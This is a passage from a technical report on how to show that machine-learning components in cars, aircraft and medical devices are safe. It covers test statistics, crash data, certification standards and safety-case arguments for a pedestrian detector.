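The calculation assumes independent trials, but successive video frames are not independent. At ten frames a second, 30,000 frames take 50 minutes to record. Suppose each approach lasts forty frames and the detector finds the pedestrian in all of them or none. The recording then contains only 750 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1 in 250 instead of 1 in 10,000.

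Test conditions must also match conditions of use. Suppose the braking system fails in 0.1 per cent of approaches by day and 3 per cent at night. If 5 per cent of the test approaches are at night, the measured failure rate is about 0.25 per cent. For a driver who meets 40 per cent of pedestrians at night, the rate is about 1.3 per cent, which is over the limit. The National Academies committee describes the same problem in medicine, where a system trained at a university hospital performs worse at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

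Testing a detector on more images of the same kind will not reveal that it relies on an irrelevant feature. The committee cites a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Testers can look for such shortcuts by changing the background and checking whether the answer changes. Random tests also don't show that a system is safe from an attacker, who searches for the worst input instead of a typical one. Researchers have fooled vision systems by putting stickers on real objects. On a well-known benchmark for attacks on images, the best networks are correct only a little over 70 per cent of the time.

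The labels have to be correct as well, and people label inconsistently. When the limit is one failure in 10,000, wrong labels can hide or outnumber the failures testers are trying to count, even if only one label in 1,000 is wrong.

Finally, the bound applies only to the model the team tested. If the team retrains the detector after 29,000 trials without a failure, it must either repeat the trials or argue that the old results still apply.

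A confidence interval accounts for the limited number of trials but not for any of these problems. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) adds that engineers can measure a probability only if they know the range of possible outcomes and what produces them. Engineers don't have complete knowledge of either on public roads.

In Finding 3-8, the National Academies committee attributes the shortfall of current components to statistical assumptions that discount rare events. The committee adds that these components cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions, and calls for redesigning them to maintain verified accuracy throughout the operating domain. Showing such accuracy by testing alone would take a very large number of tests. The coverage table for the pedestrian detector has 7,776 combinations of conditions, and 300 approaches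 for each would come to about 2.3 million. A team could test similar combinations together, but would then be assuming that the detector performs equally well on all of them.

### Why recall does not measure safety

Developers usually score a detector by its recall and precision:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP, FN and FP are the detector's numbers of true positives (pedestrians it finds), false negatives and false positives. A miss rate of 7 per cent is the same as a recall of 93 per cent.

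Recall gives every miss the same weight. The table compares two invented detectors on the same 1,000 pedestrians.

| Distance | Pedestrians | Misses, detector A | Misses, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 m | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| 30 to 50 m | 900 | 20 | 59 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 60 |
| Recall | | 96% | 94% |

Detector A has the better recall but misses a fifth of the nearer pedestrians, perhaps because the edge of the picture cuts off their legs. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs to detect people from about 30 metres, so these misses can cause a collision. Detector B's misses are nearly all further away, where the car still has time to detect the person in a later frame. Recall counts near and far misses equally, and so does average accuracy. A separate limit for each distance would distinguish these two detectors, but a team would need further limits to separate, for example, a person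 stepping into the road from one standing on the pavement.

The same scores can also be acceptable in one use and dangerous in another. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a program that searches 1,000 images, 200 of which contain stop signs. It returns 400 images, 190 of which contain a sign, so its recall is 95 per cent and its precision 47.5 per cent. This is useful for collecting training images, because people can check 400 images faster than 1,000. In a driverless car, more than half of the detections would be false, and the unnecessary stops could cause rear-end collisions.

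Precision also depends on how common the signs are. Berry's program wrongly returns about 26 per cent of the images without a sign. If only one image in 1,000 contained a sign, its precision would fall below 0.4 per cent.

Berry concludes that a specification needs to include the measures, their acceptable values and a description of how people will use the output. One possible standard is the recall and precision that people achieve on the same task, which Berry guesses is about 99 per cent for stop signs. This comparison makes the scores easier to interpret, but a car that matched human recall overall could still miss the pedestrians it most needs to detect. Berry also accepts that the final decision needs engineering judgment, for instance when one measure narrowly misses its threshold and the others pass.

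Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, propose lowering a score to reflect weaknesses in the evidence behind it. They trained a network to recognise German traffic signs and tested it on 480 images of construction signs. It found 470, a recall of 98 per cent. They then divided their confidence in this result into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, belief and uncertainty are

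b = r / (r + s + 2) and u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

so a larger test leaves less uncertainty. The resulting 95 per cent interval starts at 95.6 per cent, which they suggest as a more cautious figure than 98.

Next they considered calibration, or how well the network's stated confidence matches its results. They multiplied the belief in the recall by the belief in the calibration and moved the lost belief into uncertainty. This lowered the cautious figure to 94 per cent. They treated gaps in the test data the same way. If the data covered 99 per cent of the specified combinations of conditions, the lower end of the interval was 91 per cent, and at 90 per cent coverage it was 70 per cent.

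The method makes it harder for a good score to hide a small or incomplete test. But Herd and Burton acknowledge that they have not yet established how well the adjusted intervals match the real statistical uncertainty. The coverage figure also depends on the team's own list of conditions, so a condition missing from the list does not lower the score. The adjusted recall still gives near and distant pedestrians equal weight.

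### What mathematical proof can establish

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a defined set, including those that nobody has tested. For an image network, a typical aim is to prove that small changes to one image x never change the answer:

N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖x′ − x‖ measures how much the pixels of the two images differ, and ε is the largest difference that the proof covers.

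The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the network. In a common design, each neuron passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons, although verification programs can rule out most without checking each one. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University proved safety properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of this size, but these networks had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Later programs have verified image networks with millions of parameters, but usually only for very small changes to one image at a time.

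Bensalem and colleagues noted in 2023 that these methods limit either how many neurons the network can have or how many inputs can change. Modern networks typically have millions or billions of neurons. In 2025, the National Academies committee still judged that engineers can certify only highly restricted kinds of change. Proof is therefore realistic for a small controller or monitor with a few numerical inputs, but not for the whole behaviour of a camera-based pedestrian detector.

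Deciding what to prove is another problem, and larger proofs would not solve it. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the original image, a proof that its answer stays the same for all similar images guarantees that it misses the pedestrian in those too. Moving the camera by a metre can also change far more pixels than the proof allows. A proof that the detector finds every pedestrian would need a complete specification, which the detector lacks. Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose using analysis to find and correct faults, and then statistics to bound the failures that remain.

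### What crash data from driverless cars shows

Waymo publishes the largest crash comparison for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
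| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo takes the data on its own crashes from the reports it must send to the federal government. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, but does not adjust the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

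The serious-injury figure rests on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Chance matters with so few events, so the 95 per cent interval for Waymo's expected number is wide, from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even the upper end is about 85 per cent below the human figure. Waymo also had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and chance is very unlikely to explain that difference either.

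Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 977 incidents involving driverless or supervised test vehicles from several companies between 2021 and 2024. They removed incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or happened under manual driving, along with two that had incomplete descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they judged from the description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They found that about 22 per cent would have been reported, including doubtful cases.

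By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 per cent less often per mile than human drivers. They crashed 76 per cent less often in Phoenix and 35 per cent less often in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more often in Austin, where the sample was small (Carrier Management, 2026). Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. The study is a useful check on Waymo's analysis, but it depends on Waymo's mileage figures and on subjective judgments about each crash. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for other companies, which publish little or no mileage data.

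Infobae reports that some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human-driven fleet. They argue that this fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This partly addresses the objection by using newer cars for comparison, but it does not account for drunk or distracted drivers.

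Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) objects that rates per mile don't account for any extra travel. A driverless taxi trip that replaces a bus trip could add risk even if the taxi is safer than a private car. San Francisco recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, despite Waymo's presence, but Waymo's fleet is too small for these totals to be strong evidence about its safety.

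Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate figures can make unusual cases seem less important than they are. This is the strongest objection for a safety engineer, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle one situation badly. Teoh and colleagues mention a federal investigation of a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Neither this crash nor the record of 271 million miles of mixed driving is enough to establish whether there is a pattern of such crashes.

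The figures also combine many versions of the software. To show that a single version has fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, Waymo would need to drive that version about 14 million miles without such a crash. It would also need separate evidence for new kinds of road. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

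Deaths are rarer still. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show a lower rate. Waymo has driven that far, but in September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of one of its cars, fell, and died after being struck by another car. Even if this were the only fatal crash in 271 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

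### How far to trust a simulator

Developers can simulate millions of approaches quickly, including scenes too dangerous to stage. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each human driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence that the software can avoid some of the mistakes that kill people. But human crashes include few situations that people handle easily and software does not, such as recognising someone in an unusual costume.

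A bound from simulated trials applies only to the simulated world. Suppose reflections on wet roads make a real detector fail in one in 1,000 approaches, but the simulator does not reproduce the reflections. A billion simulated approaches would then contain none of these failures. The National Academies committee lists the difference between simulated and real data among the main causes of poor performance after release.

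To check a simulator, a team can stage approaches on a test track, recreate each one in the simulator and compare the results case by case. The failure totals can match even if the simulator has not reproduced the causes of failure. For example, the detector might fail in 10 of 200 approaches on the track and 10 of 200 in the simulator, with only one failed approach in common. The team should also compare the detector's confidence and position errors, which can differ even when it finds the pedestrian both times. The team has to repeat the comparison for each kind of weather and light that it wants to simulate.

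If a scene is too dangerous to stage, the team can only check the simulator against similar scenes and argue that it remains accurate for the dangerous one. Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at showing that they are rare. Engineers can confirm a simulated failure by recreating it on a track, but if no failures appear in simulation, the simulator may have left out the conditions that cause them.

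### What developers can show before release

The table applies the 3/n rule to requirements for emergency braking and driverless cars. The amounts assume no failures and an unchanged system.

| Requirement | Evidence needed | When it is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Fail in at most 1% of approaches in one stated condition | 300 approaches | Before release, on a test track |
| Brake hard without cause at most once in 100,000 km | 300,000 km | Before release, for example with 20 cars driving 15,000 km each |
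| Fail in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches | 30,000 approaches | Before release only with a very large test programme or a well-checked simulator |
| Cause fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers | About 14 million miles | Mostly in service, unless the developer has a large supervised test fleet |
| Cause fewer deaths than human drivers | About 250 million miles | In service |
| Fail at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | Not realistic for a single version of the software |

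Developers can also measure position errors, detection range and performance in listed kinds of weather before release. They cannot show in advance how the detector will handle things missing from the list, or whether their mix of test conditions matches real use. They can learn this only from use on the road, where failures can hurt people. Developers can limit the harm by starting with a small fleet or a restricted operating domain, and expanding only as the upper bound on the failure rate falls.

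Evidence from the road is only useful if someone records the failures. A million cars with emergency braking, each driven 300 hours a year, would accumulate 3 billion hours of driving in ten years. But if the system misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to report, and the carmaker will learn of the miss only if the car records it. Even for driverless taxis, IIHS president David Harkey says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

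## The view that regulators should rely on fixed tests or prescribed processes

Developers produce most of the evidence about their own systems, so a regulator has to decide how far to trust their judgment. One approach is to leave little to that judgment by publishing a test that every product must pass, or a list of steps that every developer must follow, and checking only whether they complied. A safety case gives developers much more freedom, because they choose the claims, the argument and most of the evidence.

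Suppose one carmaker's detector misses 6 per cent of pedestrians and another's misses 9 per cent. Under a fixed limit of 7 per cent, the first passes and the second fails, whoever assesses them. If the regulator accepted safety cases, the second carmaker could argue that its faster brakes make up for the extra misses. The argument might be correct, but approval would depend partly on how well the company argued and how expert the assessor was. The company also has an interest in finding evidence that supports its case.

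With a fixed limit, engineers also know years before a launch what they have to achieve. The limit is easier to enforce too, because a regulator can buy a car, test it and order a recall if it fails, without having to prove that the carmaker's reasoning was poor. An agency with few machine learning specialists can run a track test more easily than it can find the weak step in a long argument.

Tests suit failures common enough to appear in a test, while process rules are meant for rarer ones. Aviation authorities judge aircraft software largely by how the developer built it, because nobody can test a single version for 3 billion hours.

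### American vehicle standards

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles without government approval before sale, so they need to be able to determine whether a vehicle complies. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the law requires a federal safety standard to meet a safety need, be practicable and use objective terms. The test procedure must also be objective and allow the manufacturer to make sure that its vehicle passes.

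In 1972, after Chrysler challenged a rule on airbags and similar restraints, a federal appeals court held that an "objective" test must give the same result whenever someone repeats it under the same conditions, and that instruments must decide the outcome instead of human opinion. The court sent the rule back to the agency because the specification of the crash dummy was too loose.

Emergency braking is well suited to fixed tests. A standard can specify the dummy, the car's speed and the lighting, and the car passes if it stops before touching the dummy. Requirements such as "the detector must be robust in bad weather" or "the safety case must be convincing" would not qualify as fixed tests because they do not define what counts as passing.

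On 10 March 2026, NHTSA began a rulemaking to set performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to lead to one or more federal standards. The same conditions will apply to those standards, so to require careful driving near a school, for example, the agency would have to define "careful" as speeds and distances that an instrument can measure on a repeatable course.

Fixed standards also become outdated, and many American ones were written decades ago for vehicles with a human driver. In March 2026 NHTSA proposed to exempt automated vehicles without manual controls from the rules on gear displays, windscreen wipers and defrosters. Until a standard changes, a company needs an individual exemption to sell a vehicle that does not comply. NHTSA used to fix any conditions on such an exemption for the vehicle's whole life. It found this often impractical for automated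 vehicles, whose abilities and operating domains change, and since June 2025 its approach has been to issue operating conditions that it can revise.

American carmakers also have duties after the sale. They must recall a car with a safety defect even if it passed every test, and NHTSA requires reports of certain crashes that involve automation. Between June and December 2025 it received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026 its follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

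### Training for a published test

A carmaker can repeat a test only if the regulator publishes the details, but it can also use those details to train a learned component. Suppose a standard specifies 72 runs, covering every combination of an adult or child dummy, six speeds, three directions of movement, and daylight or darkness. A carmaker could film the same dummies on its own track and add 50,000 of the images to the training set. The detector might then find the dummies in every run and still miss one in ten real pedestrians at night.

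Developers can fit a component to a fixed test without intending to, because repeatedly rehearsing the official test has the same effect as reusing a test set. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory test and to run their emission controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An investigator could find that routine in the software, but a detector that has overfitted to the test dummies contains no such routine.

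Until 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rated pedestrian emergency braking only in daylight. That year it reported that cars with the system had about 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, but it found no benefit on dark roads without street lamps. It then introduced a night test. These findings show that a system can do well in a useful test and still give little protection in conditions the test omits. They do not prove that carmakers had designed for the daylight test, because darkness is harder for cameras anyway.

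A regulator can make training for the test harder by publishing a range of conditions and choosing from it at random. If a detector fails in a fraction f of the possible runs, its chance of passing n random runs is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a car must succeed in all 20 runs of a test, a detector that fails in 20 per cent of conditions passes about 1 per cent of the time. A detector that fails in 1 per cent of conditions passes 82 per cent of the time, so nearly one in five identical cars would fail the test. A carmaker could not be sure beforehand that its car would pass, which is hard to reconcile with self-certification.

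The regulator could instead require the car to pass every run within the range. Each run would then be repeatable, as the court demanded. But a detector that failed anywhere in the range would not comply, even if its failure rate was acceptable in the hazard analysis. The regulator would have to choose a range narrow enough for a learned component to handle without error, or allow some failures in the standard.

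### What ISO 26262 takes for granted

A process standard avoids some of these problems because it covers how the product is developed. Salay and Czarnecki checked whether a team could follow each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 for a learned component. The table applies their main findings to the pedestrian detector.

| Step | What the step assumes | Result for the detector |
|---|---|---|
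| Unit specification | A description detailed enough to implement | The team can write only a partial specification |
| Design rules | Program code, with rules such as limited use of pointers and no recursion | The rules have no clear meaning for trained parameters |
| Walk-through and inspection | A reviewer who can read the implementation | The reviewer cannot interpret the parameters |
| Choice of test cases | Requirements that divide inputs into classes with known boundaries | The method works as far as the partial specification reaches |
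| Structural coverage | Code with statements and branches that tests can reach | Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as counting activated neurons |
| Plausibility checks in use | Written conditions for a valid output | The software can check a few, such as a pedestrian's maximum height |

Other steps still apply. Engineers can test the detector's interfaces and its use of memory and processing time, and they can inject faults, for example by changing some of the network's parameters at random.

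The treatment of errors is a deeper obstacle. ISO 26262 accepts a very low rate of random hardware failures because engineers cannot eliminate them. It makes no such allowance for software, since a programmer can correct any mistake that a test reveals. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that at every integrity level, each failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment. If the detector misses 40 of 1,000 test pedestrians, the team must assess 40 known software failures, even if the hazard analysis allows 70. Retraining may remove some of these failures but create others.

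In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) considered the 34 techniques that apply to single software units. About 40 per cent did not apply to learned components at all. Many of the highly recommended techniques did apply, but mostly at the lower integrity levels, where rigour matters less.

Salay and colleagues suggested that ISO 26262 should state the purpose of each technique instead of its details. For example, the standard has a rule against using one variable name for several things, which makes code easier to understand. It could instead require any accepted technique for making an implementation clearer. A team using a neural network could then comply by, for instance, producing maps of the pixels that influenced each detection. But the team and its assessor would have to agree on whether the maps made the network clear enough. The rule would cover more technologies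 but lose some of the predictability that made it attractive.

Salay and Czarnecki later proposed showing that every feature the model uses has a causal connection to the answer, which would rule out a detector that relied on an image's average brightness. They also proposed checking why the model passed or failed each test. Both steps address real weaknesses but, as with the earlier steps, an assessor could not verify either with a simple checklist.

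The industry responded with ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, which adapts the existing safety process to AI components and adds work that ISO 26262 does not describe. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, specify and maintain the datasets, analyse the causes of the component's errors, and continue to monitor it in use. Auditors can then examine the work done at the stages that shape a detector's behaviour. The specification does not set an acceptable miss rate or a minimum number of images.

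ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for an assurance argument, which resembles a safety case. ISO 26262 already required a safety case, but Salay and Czarnecki describe it mainly as an argument that the team followed the prescribed steps with enough rigour. Such an argument works for ordinary software because engineers have long experience of what the steps achieve, but they have much less experience of how specifying data carefully affects the number of pedestrians a system fails to detect.

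### Why aviation cannot trace a network's weights

Aviation has the most demanding process rules. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers of critical software trace each requirement to the code that implements it, to find missing functions. They also trace each piece of code back to a requirement, to find code that no requirement calls for and that might do something unexpected in flight.

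In a neural network, a typical neuron calculates

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x values are its inputs and the weights w and the constant b come from training. The code for this takes a few lines, and an engineer can trace them to a requirement to multiply, add and replace negative results with zero. The same lines would run a pedestrian detector or a program that recognises birds. The difference lies in the weights, which engineers cannot trace to individual requirements, so neither check works for them.

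Test coverage fails for a related reason. In ordinary software, testers measure which statements and branches their tests have reached, because an untested branch may hide a fault. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test, such as a picture of an empty road, can therefore give 100 per cent coverage.

Werner and colleagues therefore describe DO-178 and similar standards as insufficient for systems whose developers start from data. *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, also treats existing certification specifications as inadequate for such systems and draws on EASA's framework.

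### Learning assurance

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to find and correct errors in the learning process. The developer must also show that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, including on new and slightly altered inputs. EASA described its 2024 guidance as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive rules.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main tasks. Developers set quality requirements for the data and check that the data meet them. They choose performance measures and test the model on independent data from realistic conditions. They also record how they produced each version, from the raw data to the installed model, so that an investigator can trace an error to its source. This record replaces part of the old link between requirement and code, but it doesn't explain how the model reaches its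 outputs.

Installing a network in an aircraft requires separate checks, because developers usually train it on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller one, and the conversion can change its outputs. They must show that the conversion has not degraded the model. If they later change the aircraft's computer, they must work out which objectives to assess again.

One objective asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs. Developers can calculate one from n independent test images. With probability at least 1 − δ,

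true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, the added term is 1.2 percentage points, so a measured miss rate of 4 per cent gives a limit of 5.2 per cent. The limit holds only for images from the same population as the test set.

A limit based on the training images is much harder to obtain, because training selected the model to suit them. The simplest formula covers every network that training could have produced by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ), where M is the number of possible networks. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 100,000 training images, the added term is more than 1,000 percentage points, which makes the limit useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Mathematicians have found much tighter formulas, but EASA has had to fund research into practical ways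 of meeting this objective. Developers typically combine theory with extensive testing.

EASA began turning the guidance into regulation on 10 November 2025, when it published the proposal NPA 2025-07. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely within its declared operating domain. Assurance includes controls on how developers collect, select and label data, robustness tests, and monitoring in service.

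The proposal is a general framework. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* says a second proposal will link it to the existing rules for each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026, and AVweb still described it as forthcoming in September of that year. The comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

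### An unfinished industry standard

Aviation authorities normally rely on an industry standard, such as DO-178C, for the detailed work. The equivalent for learned components, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has not yet appeared. A joint committee has worked on the subject since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026, after a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

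The first edition will cover only components that are trained on labelled examples and do not learn in flight. It will stop at level C, the middle of aviation's five assurance levels, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the two most critical levels. Developers therefore could not use it for a network whose failure might be catastrophic.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report a more basic objection from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, which is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process at the expense of the finished model. The FAA expects developers to set requirements for measurable properties, including the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Developers must also provide evidence for each. Two developers can follow the same process and produce networks that behave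 differently, so the FAA is right to ask for evidence about the network that will be used in flight. But its approach is again subject to the limits of testing that process rules were meant to overcome.

### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

Retraining is a problem when an approval covers only one version of a product. In the United States, medical device makers generally have to submit significant changes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for review. A company that wanted to retrain its network every few months could spend much of its time waiting for decisions.

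In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, together with the device. Under the agency's guidance, a plan for an AI device should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker then doesn't need a new submission for a change that follows the plan. Any other change, such as diagnosing another disease, goes through the usual review.

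Suppose a network detects diabetic eye disease, and its maker wants it to work with a new camera. The plan could require 1,000 images of diseased eyes from that camera, a miss rate of at most 7 per cent on them, and no loss of accuracy with older cameras. The maker knows in advance what it has to show, and the FDA does not have to review every version.

The plan's quality is then critical, because the FDA approves it before the new model exists. A model whose true miss rate is 8 per cent has about a 13 per cent chance of passing this test by luck. If the maker trains five such models and tests each on 1,000 new images, the chance that at least one passes is about 51 per cent. A good plan must therefore limit the number of attempts or set a stricter threshold. It must also name the patient groups to examine separately, since an average can hide a change that harms one group.

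### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies process rules across many industries. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, give users adequate information, and make human oversight possible. The systems must also be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these properties, so developers depend on technical standards to determine what is enough.

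The Act applies these duties to cars and aircraft indirectly, by requiring EU authorities to take them into account when they write the rules for those sectors. This is why EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* matches several of EASA's objectives to the articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. The Act as passed in 2024 applied the duties directly to medical devices.

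Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave final approval to postponing the duties on 16 June 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to standalone systems in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, to safety components of products that existing EU laws cover. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards were late. A prescribed process gives developers little predictability until its details are written.

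### Knowing in advance what matters

Passing a prescribed test or carrying out prescribed development steps is good evidence of safety only if the regulator chose the right tests or steps. Suppose one standard tests braking with dummies of walking pedestrians, and another requires the developer to use data that cover the operating domain. A carmaker could comply with both and still sell a detector that misses people in wheelchairs, because the regulator who wrote the braking test did not think of them and the process standard let the carmaker decide which road users to include.

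The problem also occurs in conventional software. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight control software did what its requirements specified. Those requirements allowed it to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly in response to a single faulty sensor, so tracing the code to them could not have revealed the mistake. A regulator deciding what to check in a learned component has even fewer written requirements to review.

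Regulators can add tests and steps as they learn, as IIHS did when it introduced its night test. This works reasonably well for failures common enough to show up in crash statistics. It is slow for rare failures, and developers can retrain a network many times while a committee revises a standard. In the meantime, the people who know the detector best have little reason to tell the regulator about a weakness its rules do not cover.

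## How a safety case for a learned component is built

A safety case gives the developer a reason to report such weaknesses, because the developer has to persuade an assessor that the system is acceptably safe. For example, a carmaker has to claim that its detector works for everyone in the operating domain, and the assessor can ask for evidence that it works for wheelchair users. Without that evidence, the claim is unsupported, even if nobody has shown it to be false.

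Writing out the argument also exposes its assumptions so that other people can challenge them. The method doesn't require settled rules, so a developer can use it even though nobody knows which development steps make a neural network safe. The developer states a claim and defends it with whatever evidence fits.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, accept that engineers often see assurance as slow and costly, and as an obstacle to innovation. They argue that it can support innovation if developers start the assurance argument early and make it more rigorous, because gaps in a draft show what work remains. This depends on a candid developer and a capable assessor, and safety cases have failed where either was missing.

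### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches. In the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, a box between a claim and its support explains why that support is enough. AMLAS uses Goal Structuring Notation, which calls claims "goals" and these explanations "strategies", and has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications.

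Bloomfield and Rushby want every step in the finished argument to be deductive, meaning that the upper claim must be true if the claims below it are. Suppose a carmaker claims that its detector works in all the light conditions of its domain, and supports this with separate claims for bright sun, low sun and overcast skies. The step is only suggestive until the carmaker adds that the domain has no other light conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a side claim, and it needs its own evidence. An assessor who reads it may notice that the list leaves out tunnels. If a step can't be made deductive, the developer has to acknowledge the gap.

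### An argument for the pedestrian detector

AMLAS starts with the claim that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in its defined environment. The context defines the terms in that claim. For the pedestrian detector, it would include the operating domain, the camera, the radar and brakes, and the driver, who can still intervene. If the carmaker put the same detector in a driverless taxi, the context would change and the argument would no longer apply.

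The carmaker also needs an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a proposal for automated vehicles, separates global criteria, which cover all driving in the domain, from scenario-based criteria, which cover particular situations. Suppose a global criterion allows emergency braking to fail in at most 1 per cent of approaches. The system fails in 20 per cent of approaches where a child runs out between parked cars, and in 0.5 per cent of all others. If the approaches with a child make up 2 per cent of the total, the overall failure rate is about 0.9 per cent. The system meets the global criterion but is still dangerous for children, so the carmaker needs a separate limit for that scenario.

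The argument then splits into development and deployment. For each of its six stages, AMLAS provides a pattern, which is a reusable outline that the developer completes with specific claims and evidence. The table shows the patterns applied to the pedestrian detector.

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The written requirements capture what the car needs from the detector | Stopping-distance calculation, expert review, simulation of a detector that just meets the limits |
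| Data | The images are sufficient for training and verification | Justification of the data requirements, counts for each condition, remeasured labels, log of collection decisions |
| Learning | The developers chose and trained the model appropriately | Development log, internal test results |
| Verification | The chosen model meets each requirement | Test results on new images, record of how testers kept those images from the developers |
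| Deployment | The detector still meets its requirements in the car | Track tests of the complete system, log of known errors and the car's response to each |

Hawkins and colleagues note that no dataset can guarantee that a model meets its requirements. Good data and careful training do make the test results more believable, so AMLAS attaches the arguments about data and learning at marked points beside the claim that the model meets its requirements. In the tree, that claim divides into one claim for each performance or robustness requirement, and each of these needs test results, a mathematical proof or both.

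One branch of the safety case argues that the detector misses three or more of five successive frames in at most 1 per cent of approaches. Five failures in 1,050 filmed approaches would be just enough evidence to support that limit. To rely on this evidence, the carmaker must also argue that the testers were independent, that the films represent the operating domain, and that the test computer runs the network as the car's computer does. AMLAS includes this last claim but gives no argument pattern for supporting it.

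AMLAS also records an assumption that the carmaker allocated the right requirements to the detector, which the safety case for the whole car has to justify. Even a flawless safety case for object detection in Uber's test car would not have covered the software that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

### Weighing the evidence

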